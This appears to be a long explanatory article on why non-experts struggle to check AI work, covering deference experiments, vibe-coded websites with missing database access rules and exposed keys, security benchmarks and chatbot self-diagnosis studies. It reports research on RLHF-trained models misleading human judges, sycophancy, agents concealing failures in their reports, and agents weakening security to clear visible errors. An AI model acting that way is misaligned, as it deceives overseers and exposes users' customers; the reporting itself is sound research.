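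In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and used hidden instructions to make a chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of their three experiments, people's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot raised people's confidence even after errors. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback on each answer did not remove the pattern.

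From those two numbers we can work out when such deference pays. If the chatbot is right with probability $p$, the average change in accuracy is

$$25p - 15(1-p),$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above 37.5 per cent. Today's assistants surely exceed that on most questions that people ask them. Deferring can be a good policy overall. The trouble was that a wrong answer felt much like a right one.

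*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses worse, and their confidence did not reliably separate correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. Correct explanations brought no significant improvement, though a trial of this size could easily miss a modest one.

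### Judging AI by what people find hard

A person who can't judge a result can still consider how good the assistant generally is. This often works with human workers. A developer who can build a working booking calendar probably also knows to keep strangers out of the customer list, because most developers learn to protect data before they get far with building calendars.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people judge AI the way they judge other people. They used 414 school mathematics problems, of which ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 per cent and people solved an average of 67 per cent. A problem's difficulty for people was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it, yet participants who earned money for accurate predictions expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard. As problems became harder for people, participants' expectations of ChatGPT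 fell about half as steeply as their expectations of another person. Seeing ChatGPT solve a problem that people find hard also raised their opinion of it more than seeing it solve an easy one.

Experience only partly corrected this. In another experiment, 117 people chose 60 times whether to hand a problem to a human or to an AI, and learned after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66 per cent of the time on both easy and hard problems, while the human succeeded 78 per cent of the time on easy problems and 23 per cent on hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the hard problems, but at the end, 34 per cent of those whose AI had a name and a human-like manner chose it for everything, compared with 15 per cent of those who saw the same AI presented as a "black box".

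The mistake did little harm in this experiment. Over 20 final problems, half of each kind, using the AI throughout would yield about 13.2 successes, compared with 14.4 under the best policy. It would do much more harm if the task that the AI does badly were the one protecting customers' data.

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied how people react to errors, using a chatbot that answers parents' questions. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one and advice on baby food are both useless, but the first looks like a reasonable misunderstanding. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers of one kind or the other. Afterwards, 49 per cent of those who had seen the reasonable-looking errors chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39 per cent of those who had seen the strange ones. The reasonable-looking errors reduced trust in the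 chatbot less, even though parents had rated both kinds as equally useless.

In a preregistered experiment reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents if it succeeded. If people judge AI as they judge humans, failures on simple diagrams should have lowered bids more. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that chance could explain.

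The two sets of results may be compatible. Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues watched all ten attempts and then read a summary of the error rate, so they hardly needed to guess how good the tool was. In the mathematics experiment, people had to predict one result after seeing at most one other. People may rely most on how hard a task is for humans when they have little direct evidence of the tool's ability, as with the shop owner and security.

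### Why unseen errors teach nothing

Participants bid less for the chance to use the tool when they had seen it fail more often. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. We should not expect bids to match these values exactly, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have disliked gambling, but they seem to have adjusted in the right direction, though only weakly.

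They could learn it at all because the researchers showed them which diagrams had failed. Outside the laboratory, users have to find the failures themselves. If an assistant's error rate is $e$ and a user recognises a share $d$ of its errors, the rate she experiences is

$$e_{\text{seen}} = d \times e.$$

If an assistant errs 30 per cent of the time, an expert who recognises nine in ten of its errors sees an error rate of 27 per cent. An outsider who recognises a third of them sees a rate of 10 per cent, and may conclude that the expert is fussy. If there is a kind of error she never recognises, no amount of use will change her mind about it, because her experience would be the same whether the assistant made no such errors or made one every day.

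Better models can widen the gap between what users see and what happens. In this invented example, a new model removes most of the errors that stop a program from running and only a few of the others:

| | Visible errors per 100 tasks | Hidden errors per 100 tasks | All errors | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| Newer model | 2 | 8 | 10 | 80% |

An outsider sees the newer model as ten times as safe as the older one, when the real improvement is threefold. Her trust therefore rises faster than the assistant's quality, and she sees so few errors that she loses the habit of looking for them.

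The shop owner could ask a programmer what goes wrong when he uses the same assistant to build websites. This would help her more than another test open to any user, which is to ask the assistant about a subject you know well and count its mistakes. If she questioned it about her own trade, she would get real evidence about how it handles retail, but the mathematics problems show how poorly success on one kind of task can predict success on another.

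### Tests that pass either way

Outsiders do check things. The trouble is often that their proxy checks would come out the same whether the work was good or bad.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers also take shortcuts. Some treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and some assumed that code was correct because it passed its unit tests (small automatic tests of separate parts of a program).

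These habits made more sense when people did all the writing. A clear, well-organised contract used to take a person time and some knowledge of contracts, so its clarity was some evidence, though weak, of the writer's competence. A language model can write an equally clear contract whether or not the clauses are right.

A test is less useful the more often bad work passes it. Suppose that 70 per cent of generated booking sites keep customers' details private, and that a test booking succeeds on 99 per cent of private sites and 99 per cent of leaky ones. After a successful booking, the shop owner should still think there is a 70 per cent chance that her site is private. Suppose she then makes bookings under two different names and tries to open one customer's page while logged in as the other. If 99 per cent of private sites block her and only 10 per cent of leaky ones do, being blocked should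 raise her estimate to about 96 per cent.

The second test takes perhaps five minutes and requires no programming, but an outsider doesn't know that this is the thing to test. Asking the agent to write the tests may help, but if it overlooked the access rule in the code, it may overlook it in the tests too, and all the tests will then pass.

### How training can make errors more convincing

Some errors are hard to notice partly because of how developers train their models. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that would score well. If the raters miss an error, training does not discourage it, and a wrong but convincing answer can score as well as a correct one.

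In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judges had three to ten minutes per answer. The training made answers more persuasive but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems. Some of the trained model's faulty programs passed the simple tests the judges wrote and were also harder to read.

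Those models are now old, developers have since changed their methods, and a judge given an hour would have caught more. But the pressure remains. Mitchell and colleagues describe later research in which flattering models agreed with users more often than human judges did, yet users preferred and trusted them more. They also cite an analysis of real conversations with Claude, in which users gave favourable ratings to exchanges that left their beliefs less accurate. A developer who trains on ratings like these would reward the model for the wrong thing, and outsiders' ratings are likely to be least reliable on the tasks they cannot check.

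People who cannot read an assistant's work rely heavily on its own account of that work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that concealed failures. Such reports may have causes other than training on human approval, but they are a particular problem for outsiders, who cannot compare them with the code as a programmer can. If the agent could not set up the access rules and leaves that out of its final message, the shop owner will read a cheerful summary that presents the site as finished.

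### Trusting doctors and mechanics

People routinely delegate work they don't fully understand. Hardly any patients could check a surgeon's work, and most drivers could not check a mechanic's. If they all insisted on checking, few operations would take place and many cars would go unrepaired. It is fair to ask why an AI assistant should be held to a stricter standard.

Patients trust surgeons partly because of safeguards that do not depend on the patients' own judgement. Surgeons are licensed and can be held liable, and their colleagues see their results. Similarly, the next mechanic to work on a car can see what the last one did. These safeguards often fail, as research on credence goods shows, but they give people who can judge the work some chance to look at it.

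Assistants have some support of this kind. Developers test their models before release and have reputations to protect. Because so many people use the same model, somebody is likely to report a common fault. This is a good reason to trust an assistant with a common task whose failures people notice, but a weaker reason to trust the rules in one shop's database.

Professionals also have limits that their clients can see. A dentist does not offer to draft leases, and if a patient describes a problem outside his field, he will usually hesitate or refer her to somebody else. Even a layperson can recognize that as a warning. An AI assistant answers questions about leases and toothaches in the same confident prose. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which models tended not to express uncertainty even when they lacked the knowledge to answer.

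Finally, the patient knows that she did not perform the operation, whereas the shop owner may well feel that she built the website herself. She chose the colours, wrote the cancellation policy and asked for a dozen changes, which the agent made while she watched. Similarly, people who received an AI's plan for a camping trip felt more confident in their own ability to plan one. The shop owner is less likely to think of getting a second opinion than a patient who doubts her surgeon, because she regards the work as her own.

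## Newcomers who publish generated code

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, introduced the term vibe coding in a February 2025 post. *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (Geng, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) quotes the post, in which he described accepting every change without reading it and pasting error messages back to the AI until the errors went away. He thought this was fine for "throwaway weekend projects". Karpathy could have read the code if something had gone badly wrong, but many people who now build software this way could not.

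Lovable, a platform that builds web applications from a description, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026 (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*). Newcomers to programming are probably a large group, since Lovable's competitor Replit advertises that users need no coding at all, but their share is unknown.

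### One build, from request to publication

Suppose the shop owner asks an agent for a site where customers can see free slots, book one and get a text reminder. A few minutes later she has a working page. She clicks through it, finds that the "Book" button does nothing on her phone, and tells the agent, which fixes it. She makes a test booking, gets the reminder and presses "Publish".

When a customer opens the site, the browser downloads the page and the code that runs it. That code then queries a database for free slots. Many generated sites use a hosted database such as Supabase, which a browser can query directly. Each query carries a key that identifies the shop's project, and this key is meant to be public. The database restricts access through row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each visitor may read or change. If the rules are missing, anyone can copy the key from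 the page and use it to request the whole customer list.

The shop owner cannot discover this by clicking her buttons, because they send only the queries that the agent wrote for them, while a stranger can send any query.

Other keys must stay secret. The service that sends the text reminders charges for each message and uses a key to identify whom to bill. The agent should keep that key on a server. If it puts the key in the page's code instead, the reminders still arrive, but every visitor's browser downloads a copy of the key.

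| Fault | What the shop owner sees | What a stranger could do |
|---|---|---|
| "Book" button is broken | Nothing happens when she clicks | Nothing |
| Reminders go out a day late | Her test reminder is late | Nothing |
| No rule about who may read bookings | A working site | Copy every name and phone number |
| No rule about who may change bookings | A working site | Move or delete appointments |
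| Secret key is in the page's code | A working site | Send texts at her expense |

Testing by clicking can even introduce a fault. Suppose the agent's first version let customers read only their own bookings. The calendar needs access to everyone's bookings to show which slots are taken, so it shows other customers' slots as free. The shop owner complains, and the quickest repair is to let everybody read the bookings table, which fixes the calendar but also exposes customers' phone numbers.

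In published applications, Deng and colleagues found 100 vulnerabilities created when an agent fixed a visible problem by weakening a protection. In one case, the agent got around a login error by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code.

### How newcomers test

Geng and colleagues watched 19 students spend an hour building a budgeting application with Replit, which does not display code unless the user asks for it. Nine were taking an introductory programming course and ten an advanced software engineering course. The students wrote no automated tests, but they tried out or reloaded the application 1,164 times. About 92 per cent of these actions were tests of ordinary use, such as entering an expense, and 2 per cent were tests of unusual input, such as a negative number.

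Part of the reason may be that basic features kept breaking, so students rarely got as far as testing unusual cases. A 2026 model would leave them more time for that. But odd inputs, such as a negative number typed into a form, still go through the page the agent built, so a student who tried hundreds of them might never find out that strangers could read the database.

Reading or editing code and logs made up only 7 per cent of what the students did. Nine of the ten advanced students looked at some code, compared with four of the nine beginners. Beginners also wrote more debugging prompts that contained almost no useful information, such as "it's still not working". These beginners had at least started a programming course, so the shop owner would probably read even less code.

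*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code: 54 with no programming background, 54 novices and 54 professionals. All three groups had similar opinions of the code and knew that it could look right but hide deeper problems. Only people without a programming background reported never checking it before use, whereas about 45 per cent of professionals said they always checked it. The less experienced people were also more likely to ask the AI to try again than to look for the bug themselves.

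The survey relies on people's own accounts of their habits, and the grouping by experience is somewhat unreliable. Of the 96 participants who were asked about their experience twice, four weeks apart, 25 put themselves in a different group the second time. Still, the survey suggests that many newcomers already know that generated code can be faulty, though this general knowledge does not help the shop owner find the fault in her own site.

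More than half of the professionals surveyed did not always check generated code either, but professionals have more options when something goes wrong. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that the experienced developers it observed avoided pure vibe coding. It contrasts them with a user in a study by Chou and colleagues who pasted 31 error messages in a row back to the AI.

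### Code that works and code that is secure

In a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues, which Geng and colleagues cite, programmers with an AI assistant were more likely than those without one to write insecure code, and also more likely to believe their code was secure. The participants could program, and assistants then typically wrote one function at a time, so the result is weak evidence about a newcomer who asks a 2026 agent for a whole site.

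Benchmarks give a more current picture of the code itself. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 programming tasks from real open-source projects. Each task uses a feature that a human developer first wrote insecurely and someone later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that did not mention the flaw. They then ran separate tests for whether the feature worked and whether it was secure.

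The agent that produced the most working code, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote a working feature for 57 per cent of the tasks. Only 11.8 per cent of its solutions were both working and secure, so about four in five of the features that worked had a security flaw.

Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, tests newer models on an extended version of SusVibes with its own scoring. The first two rows below come from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The others come from Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026) and *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

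| Agent and model (month tested or reported, 2026) | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 (February) | 55.3% | 7.8% | 47.5% | 14% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 (April) | 84.9% | 24.0% | 60.9% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra (September) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 (September) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 43% |

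Between the first row and the last, newer models raised the share of secure solutions almost fivefold, and a feature that works is now three times as likely to be secure. But the share of solutions in the "works but is insecure" column is about the same as it was at the start. That column matters most to someone who tests by clicking, because she would wrongly accept those solutions. Far fewer solutions are broken, but she could have seen those failures for herself.

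These percentages do not show that agents write less secure code than people, because the researchers chose tasks that human developers had got wrong the first time. The original developers would score zero. The projects are also large, averaging 236,000 lines of code, while the typical application in Deng and colleagues' collection has about 8,000. Most of the tasks are much less familiar than writing an access rule for a booking site.

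Better code does not necessarily make checking cheaper. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, also from Endor Labs, Haynes (2026) calculates that Fable 5.1 produced its secure solutions for about $10 each. But a buyer who wants only those has to pay someone to read every solution, which he estimates would cost $7,800 for the whole run. His company sells an alternative to that reading, so the estimate may be high.

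### What the wording of a request changes

Deng and colleagues tested whether users could get safer code by asking differently. They took 70 vulnerabilities from real applications, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the feature that had introduced it. They did this three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in all. The standard condition used a mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and a short request like one a non-expert might write.

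| Condition | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request, mid-range model | 25.7% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Request adds "write well-structured code" | 22.9% |
| Request adds "review your changes" | 23.8% |
| Agent has an extra set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request adds "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

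Telling the agent that the code must be ready for production cut the rate by more than half in this experiment, and a newcomer can do that without knowing anything about security. Asking the agent to review its own changes barely helped. The detailed technical request did worst, apparently because the agent followed the instructions literally and left out protections they did not mention. A shop owner who copies a professional-looking specification from the internet could therefore end up with a less secure site than if she had asked in her own words.

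The percentages are not the chance of a flaw in an ordinary task, because an agent had already produced each of these flaws once. But moderate risks can add up across a site. If a site has six places where a flaw could appear, each with an independent 25.7 per cent chance, the chance of at least one flaw is 83 per cent. At 11 per cent each, it is still 50 per cent.

In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw came back, the risk was mentioned in the agent's log or output. The agent often left a warning or a comment in the code instead of fixing the problem. A programmer reading the code might notice such a comment, but the shop owner never opens the file.

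### Scans of published applications

In March 2025, Matt Palmer and a colleague at Replit, a competitor of Lovable, examined 1,645 sites from Lovable's public showcase. Their script opened each home page, recorded the queries the page sent to outside services, and changed them to ask for all the data (Palmer, 2025, *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*). It found inadequate access rules on 170 sites, or 10.3 per cent. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys.

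The 10 per cent figure may be an underestimate, because the script did not log in or go beyond the home page and so probably missed many exposed tables, and because the showcase presumably featured Lovable's more polished projects. But some tables might hold nothing private, and the sites are now more than a year and a half old. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the official record of the flaw, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. It also notes that Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their application.

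Deng and colleagues looked more closely at fewer applications. They searched GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and found 9,041 public projects in which Claude Code or Lovable had written at least 90 per cent of the code. Of these, 984 were web applications that anyone could visit. They picked 200 of the applications at random and had AI tools audit the code four times. Two of the researchers then checked each remaining report against the code and the live site, and counted a vulnerability only if both thought an attacker could exploit it.

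They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91 per cent) had at least one, and those typically had about six. Roughly two thirds of the vulnerabilities were critical or high in severity. Access control faults, such as the shop owner's missing rule, affected 64 per cent of the applications. One application belonged to a healthcare provider and exposed a large amount of customer information.

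Palmer's script checked for one kind of fault from the front page, while Deng and colleagues read all the code and counted every kind. The difference between their results therefore does not mean that sites became nine times worse between the two scans.

Fault rates also depend heavily on how a fault is defined. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) confirmed 75 security findings in applications generated for the study, but only 13 were critical or high severity. Most were low-severity configuration issues, and some resulted from the researchers' test setup. A headline that gives only the share of applications with "at least one vulnerability" doesn't distinguish a minor missing setting from an open customer database.

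Deng and colleagues also traced the causes of the faults. In 55.5 per cent of them, the agent had left out a protection that the user had not asked for, such as checking permissions on the server. Only 0.8 per cent followed from an insecure instruction that the researchers could find in the project, though many instructions leave no record there. Another 6.1 per cent depended on a step that the agent had left to the user. For example, one application saved backups of its database and relied on the owner to keep them private, but the owner uploaded them to GitHub, where anyone could read them.

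Code that relied on an invented technical detail caused only 1.1 per cent of cases. Most invented details stop a program from working, so users notice and have them fixed. Those that reached the public let the application keep running with its protection switched off, which users didn't notice when they tested it by clicking through it.

### Two documented exposures

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026. Its founder said publicly that he had not written a single line of its code. Researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors would and, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, found the database key in the page's code within minutes. Row-level security would have made the key harmless, but the database had none.

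Anyone with the key could rewrite posts and read roughly 1.5 million login tokens for agents, 35,000 email addresses and more than 4,000 private conversations, some of which contained secret keys for other services. The team needed several attempts but finished the repairs about three hours after Wiz first made contact. After the first repairs closed off the most sensitive tables, Wiz could still edit other people's posts.

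Moltbook's founder was not a typical newcomer. Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20,000 emails* reports that he already ran another company, Octane AI. He also said he had a technical vision for the site's architecture. Moltbook was also famous, which is why security researchers examined it. A hair salon's booking site could have the same fault for years without anybody reporting it.

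Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages, shows how a repair can pass a sensible test and still leave data exposed. Palmer found he could read the email addresses of about 500 users. Two months later, the access rules seemed to work for people who had logged in. But when he removed the part of the query that showed he was logged in, the rules no longer applied, and he could read the data again and add a record marking himself as having paid.

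The shop owner's best simple test is to log in as one customer and try to open another's booking. Linkable might well have passed that test. She would also have had to try it without logging in, and by editing the query itself. A Lovable employee maintained Linkable, so this was not a beginner's mistake.

### Newcomers, professionals and the alternatives

None of these scans shows how often newcomers publish insecure sites. Palmer's script and Deng and colleagues' audit recorded an application's flaws but not who built it. Someone who writes a description of a project and stores it on GitHub may be more technical than the shop owner, and a professional can let an agent write 90 per cent of the code.

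Newcomers' first versions may be about as secure as professionals'. In Anthropic's records of Claude Code, users left most decisions about how to do the work to the agent, so it would choose most of the access rules for either group. Professionals' sites should become more secure than newcomers' afterwards, as professionals read the rules, question strange repairs or recognise warnings. If so, an average over both groups makes newcomers' sites look safer than they are, but nobody has measured by how much.

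Whether vibe coding has made things worse also depends on what would have happened without it. If the shop owner had learned to program and written the site by hand, she could easily have made the same mistake, since experienced developers made all the mistakes in SusVibes. More likely, she would have given up halfway, and the unfinished site would not have leaked anything. Scope expansion matters most in this second case, because without AI there would have been no site to put at risk.

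Her most realistic alternative was probably a ready-made booking service. Professionals maintain it, and because many other people use it, someone is more likely to notice a serious fault. It also costs a monthly fee and may not do quite what she wants. A fair comparison would require auditing a random sample of generated booking sites and the services that small shops would otherwise use. None of the scans here did this, or included a sample of hand-written sites.

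### Where the risk is small

Much generated software is never used by strangers. In Deng and colleagues' collection, only 11 per cent of the web applications had a working public address. If the shop owner builds a staff rota tool that runs on her own laptop, an access-control fault would matter very little, because the tool has no visitors who could read one another's data. She can compare its rotas with the ones she used to write by hand, and she should keep a backup.

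*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a more ambitious success, in which one of its authors, a primary-school teacher, built an application for managing school trips. She wrote a specification, tested the result and had the AI correct the bugs, all in Romanian. The paper concludes that the tool still makes significant mistakes but can let non-programmers get the applications they need without expert help.

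She was well prepared for this, having finished an online course in Google's AI tools and made more than 20 smaller things with them. She also knew from her job what a school trip organiser needs, so she could judge whether the application was useful. That knowledge would not help her judge whether it would keep pupils' details private on the open internet.

### What platform scans can find

A platform can run checks for some faults that users cannot see. It can search a page's code for secret keys and check whether each database table has any access rules, both of which are easy to run.

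A security scan can miss a rule that exists but is wrong. Lovable added a scan in April 2025, but Palmer objected that it checked only whether a table had a rule. The shop owner's bookings table would pass such a scan because it has a rule, even though that rule lets everybody read the table. To detect the problem, the scanner would have to determine that customers need to know which slots are taken but not who took them. A pass could leave her worse off than no scan if she responds by storing more customer data.

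Scans that use AI to read the code can find more flaws. Deng and colleagues asked two security researchers to examine 20 of the applications without seeing the AI audits, and everything they found was already in the audits. On a practice site with known flaws, the audits found 96 per cent of them. So AI tools can find many of the flaws that coding agents leave, at least with four audits per application.

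Audits also raise false alarms. After the researchers merged duplicates, about six of the roughly 11 distinct warnings per application were real. The shop owner could not tell which ones were real, but she could ask the agent to fix all 11. If a fix stopped the calendar from showing which slots were taken, she would notice and ask the agent to repair it.

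## Self-diagnosis with chatbots

The shop owner can ask her agent to fix all 11 warnings about her site because an unnecessary repair does little harm. If she treated symptoms the same way, she would go to the hospital with every headache. The person with the symptoms is usually the first to decide whether they need a doctor, and many people now use a chatbot to help them decide.

### How many people ask, and what they do next

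KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, polled 1,343 adults around the end of February 2026. In the previous year, 29 per cent had asked an AI tool about their physical health, and 16 per cent had used one to help decide whether to seek medical care. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* gives similar figures from June, with 25 per cent of adults using chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms and 15 per cent to help decide whether to go to a doctor. In a second poll, from May, KFF (2026) found that 29 per cent ask AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17 per cent two years earlier.

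Company figures are harder to interpret. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* says, citing OpenAI, that around 40 million American adults ask for health advice every day, while Medical Brief describes them only as people. The second version is more plausible, because the first would mean that about 15 per cent of American adults use one company's product for health every day, when only 29 per cent use any AI tool for health even monthly.

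None of this shows that people attempt more than they used to, because that depends on what they would have done without the chatbot. Someone who would have searched the web was going to diagnose herself anyway. Someone who would have seen a doctor has taken over part of the doctor's job, and someone who would have done nothing now has some advice.

Most users seem to consult chatbots in addition to getting medical care. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults from late 2025. Of those who had used AI for health in the past month, 59 per cent had used it for research before seeing a doctor and 56 per cent afterwards. In KFF's first poll, 58 per cent of people who had asked AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider.

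In a Gallup survey, 14 per cent of recent users of AI for health said they had skipped a visit in the past month because of what the AI told them. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* asks specifically about visits that people would otherwise have made. It therefore comes closer than most survey questions to measuring the effect of the AI's advice, though it relies on people's own account of what they would have done. It also doesn't establish whether they needed the visit, and skipping one for a common cold is a benefit. Gallup projects the result to 14 million adults, but 14 per cent of the quarter of adults who have ever used AI for health would be only about 9 million, so the percentage is safer to use than the projection.

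Web searches may already have replaced some doctor's visits. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a rise in searches for a symptom predicted fewer outpatient visits for it. PBS describes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether an ailment justifies taking time off for an appointment. She would have had to make that decision even without chatbots. Chatbots therefore probably do less to expand what people attempt in medicine than in programming, where many users would never have started without them. It matters more whether people judge their symptoms better with a chatbot than without one.

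### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 British adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions worth considering.

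The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models or to a control group. Members of the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions that had influenced their choice.

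The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario, with no participant involved, and searched the participants' conversations for any mention of a relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition comes up in a participant's conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

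On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 per cent of the time. Participants who used them named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 per cent.

The control group did about as well as the chatbot users on the level of care and better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of getting one right. If a third of the chatbot users' answers named a relevant condition, those odds imply that about 47 per cent of the control group's answers did.

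As the table shows, the models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time when given all the facts, but one came up in only about 69 per cent of the chatbot users' conversations and about 34 per cent of their final answers. The larger drop came after a relevant condition had appeared in the conversation.

The models also recommended the wrong level of care nearly half the time, even when given every fact. A participant who had entered the whole scenario and followed the answer would still often have gone to the wrong place for care.

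### One headache, two answers

The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reproduces messages from two participants given the same scenario of a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Bean and colleagues attribute these symptoms to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain).

The first participant told GPT-4o about all three symptoms but not how the headache had started. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache. It recommended a dark, quiet room, fluids and painkillers, and advised seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse.

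The participant then had to decide whether a migraine fitted. That sounded reasonable, because light often hurts during a migraine. To doubt it, she would have needed to know that a stiff neck can point to something more dangerous, and that doctors worry about severe headaches that come on suddenly. This gap in her knowledge kept her from noticing that the answer was wrong, and it is probably also why she didn't mention the sudden start in her first message.

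The second participant wrote that the headache had come on "suddenly" and was the "worst headache ever". GPT-4o told this person to seek emergency care at once and named meningitis and a brain haemorrhage as possible causes.

Both the first participant and GPT-4o were at fault. A stiff neck and pain from light are warning signs even when a headache doesn't start suddenly. A doctor who heard about them would have asked how the headache began, but GPT-4o asked no questions.

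In a random sample of 30 conversations, Bean and colleagues found that 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. One user mentioned severe stomach pain but not where it was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion instead of gallstones. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the model towards one explanation.

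This problem is worse in medicine than in programming. A coding agent can open the shop owner's files and find facts she never thought to mention, but a chatbot usually has no information about her headache beyond what she types.

### Choosing among the suggestions

In the Oxford experiment, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 per cent of these were on the doctors' lists. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7 per cent of these were on the lists. Someone who picked at random from the models' suggestions would have been right 34 per cent of the time, so the participants' judgement added less than five percentage points.

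A layperson can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct list of possible causes. Suppose a chatbot lists migraine, tension headache and brain haemorrhage. A layperson may look for the best match to their symptoms and settle on migraine, which is far more common than a brain haemorrhage. A doctor may also think migraine is more likely, but she would rule out the haemorrhage first because missing it could kill the patient.

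Waiting for the outcome is a poor check too. Most minor illnesses clear up on their own, so a patient who gets better learns little about whether the chatbot's diagnosis was right. If the illness is serious, she may discover a wrong diagnosis too late. She could also ask a doctor, but some people use the chatbot to find out whether they need to see one.

One participant found a better check. According to Bean and colleagues, the participant seems to have deliberately withheld some information and used it later to test the model's suggestions. For example, a woman whose stomach pain comes on after meals could leave that out and, if the chatbot suggests gallstones, look up whether they cause pain after eating. She would then be testing the suggestion against evidence the chatbot did not have. But without that fact, the chatbot may miss the right answer.

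Bean and colleagues did not test why the control group did better at naming conditions. One possible reason is that a health website's page about gallstones lists the usual symptoms, so a reader may notice one she has but would not have thought to mention to a chatbot. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes online health information as fragmented and inconsistent, whereas a chatbot combines it into one coherent answer. The combined answer is easier to read, but it can hide disagreement that would have made a reader suspicious.

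### Made-up symptoms and older models

Real patients might do better or worse than the participants in the Oxford experiment, who were not ill and earned £2.25 for taking part. A person in real pain would probably read the answers more carefully, and she could notice things about her body that no scenario mentions. But she might be frightened, and nobody would have written out her symptoms for her in clear English.

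The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, using models from that year. In an article carried by The Star, an OpenAI spokesperson said that current models are much better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers replies that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain.

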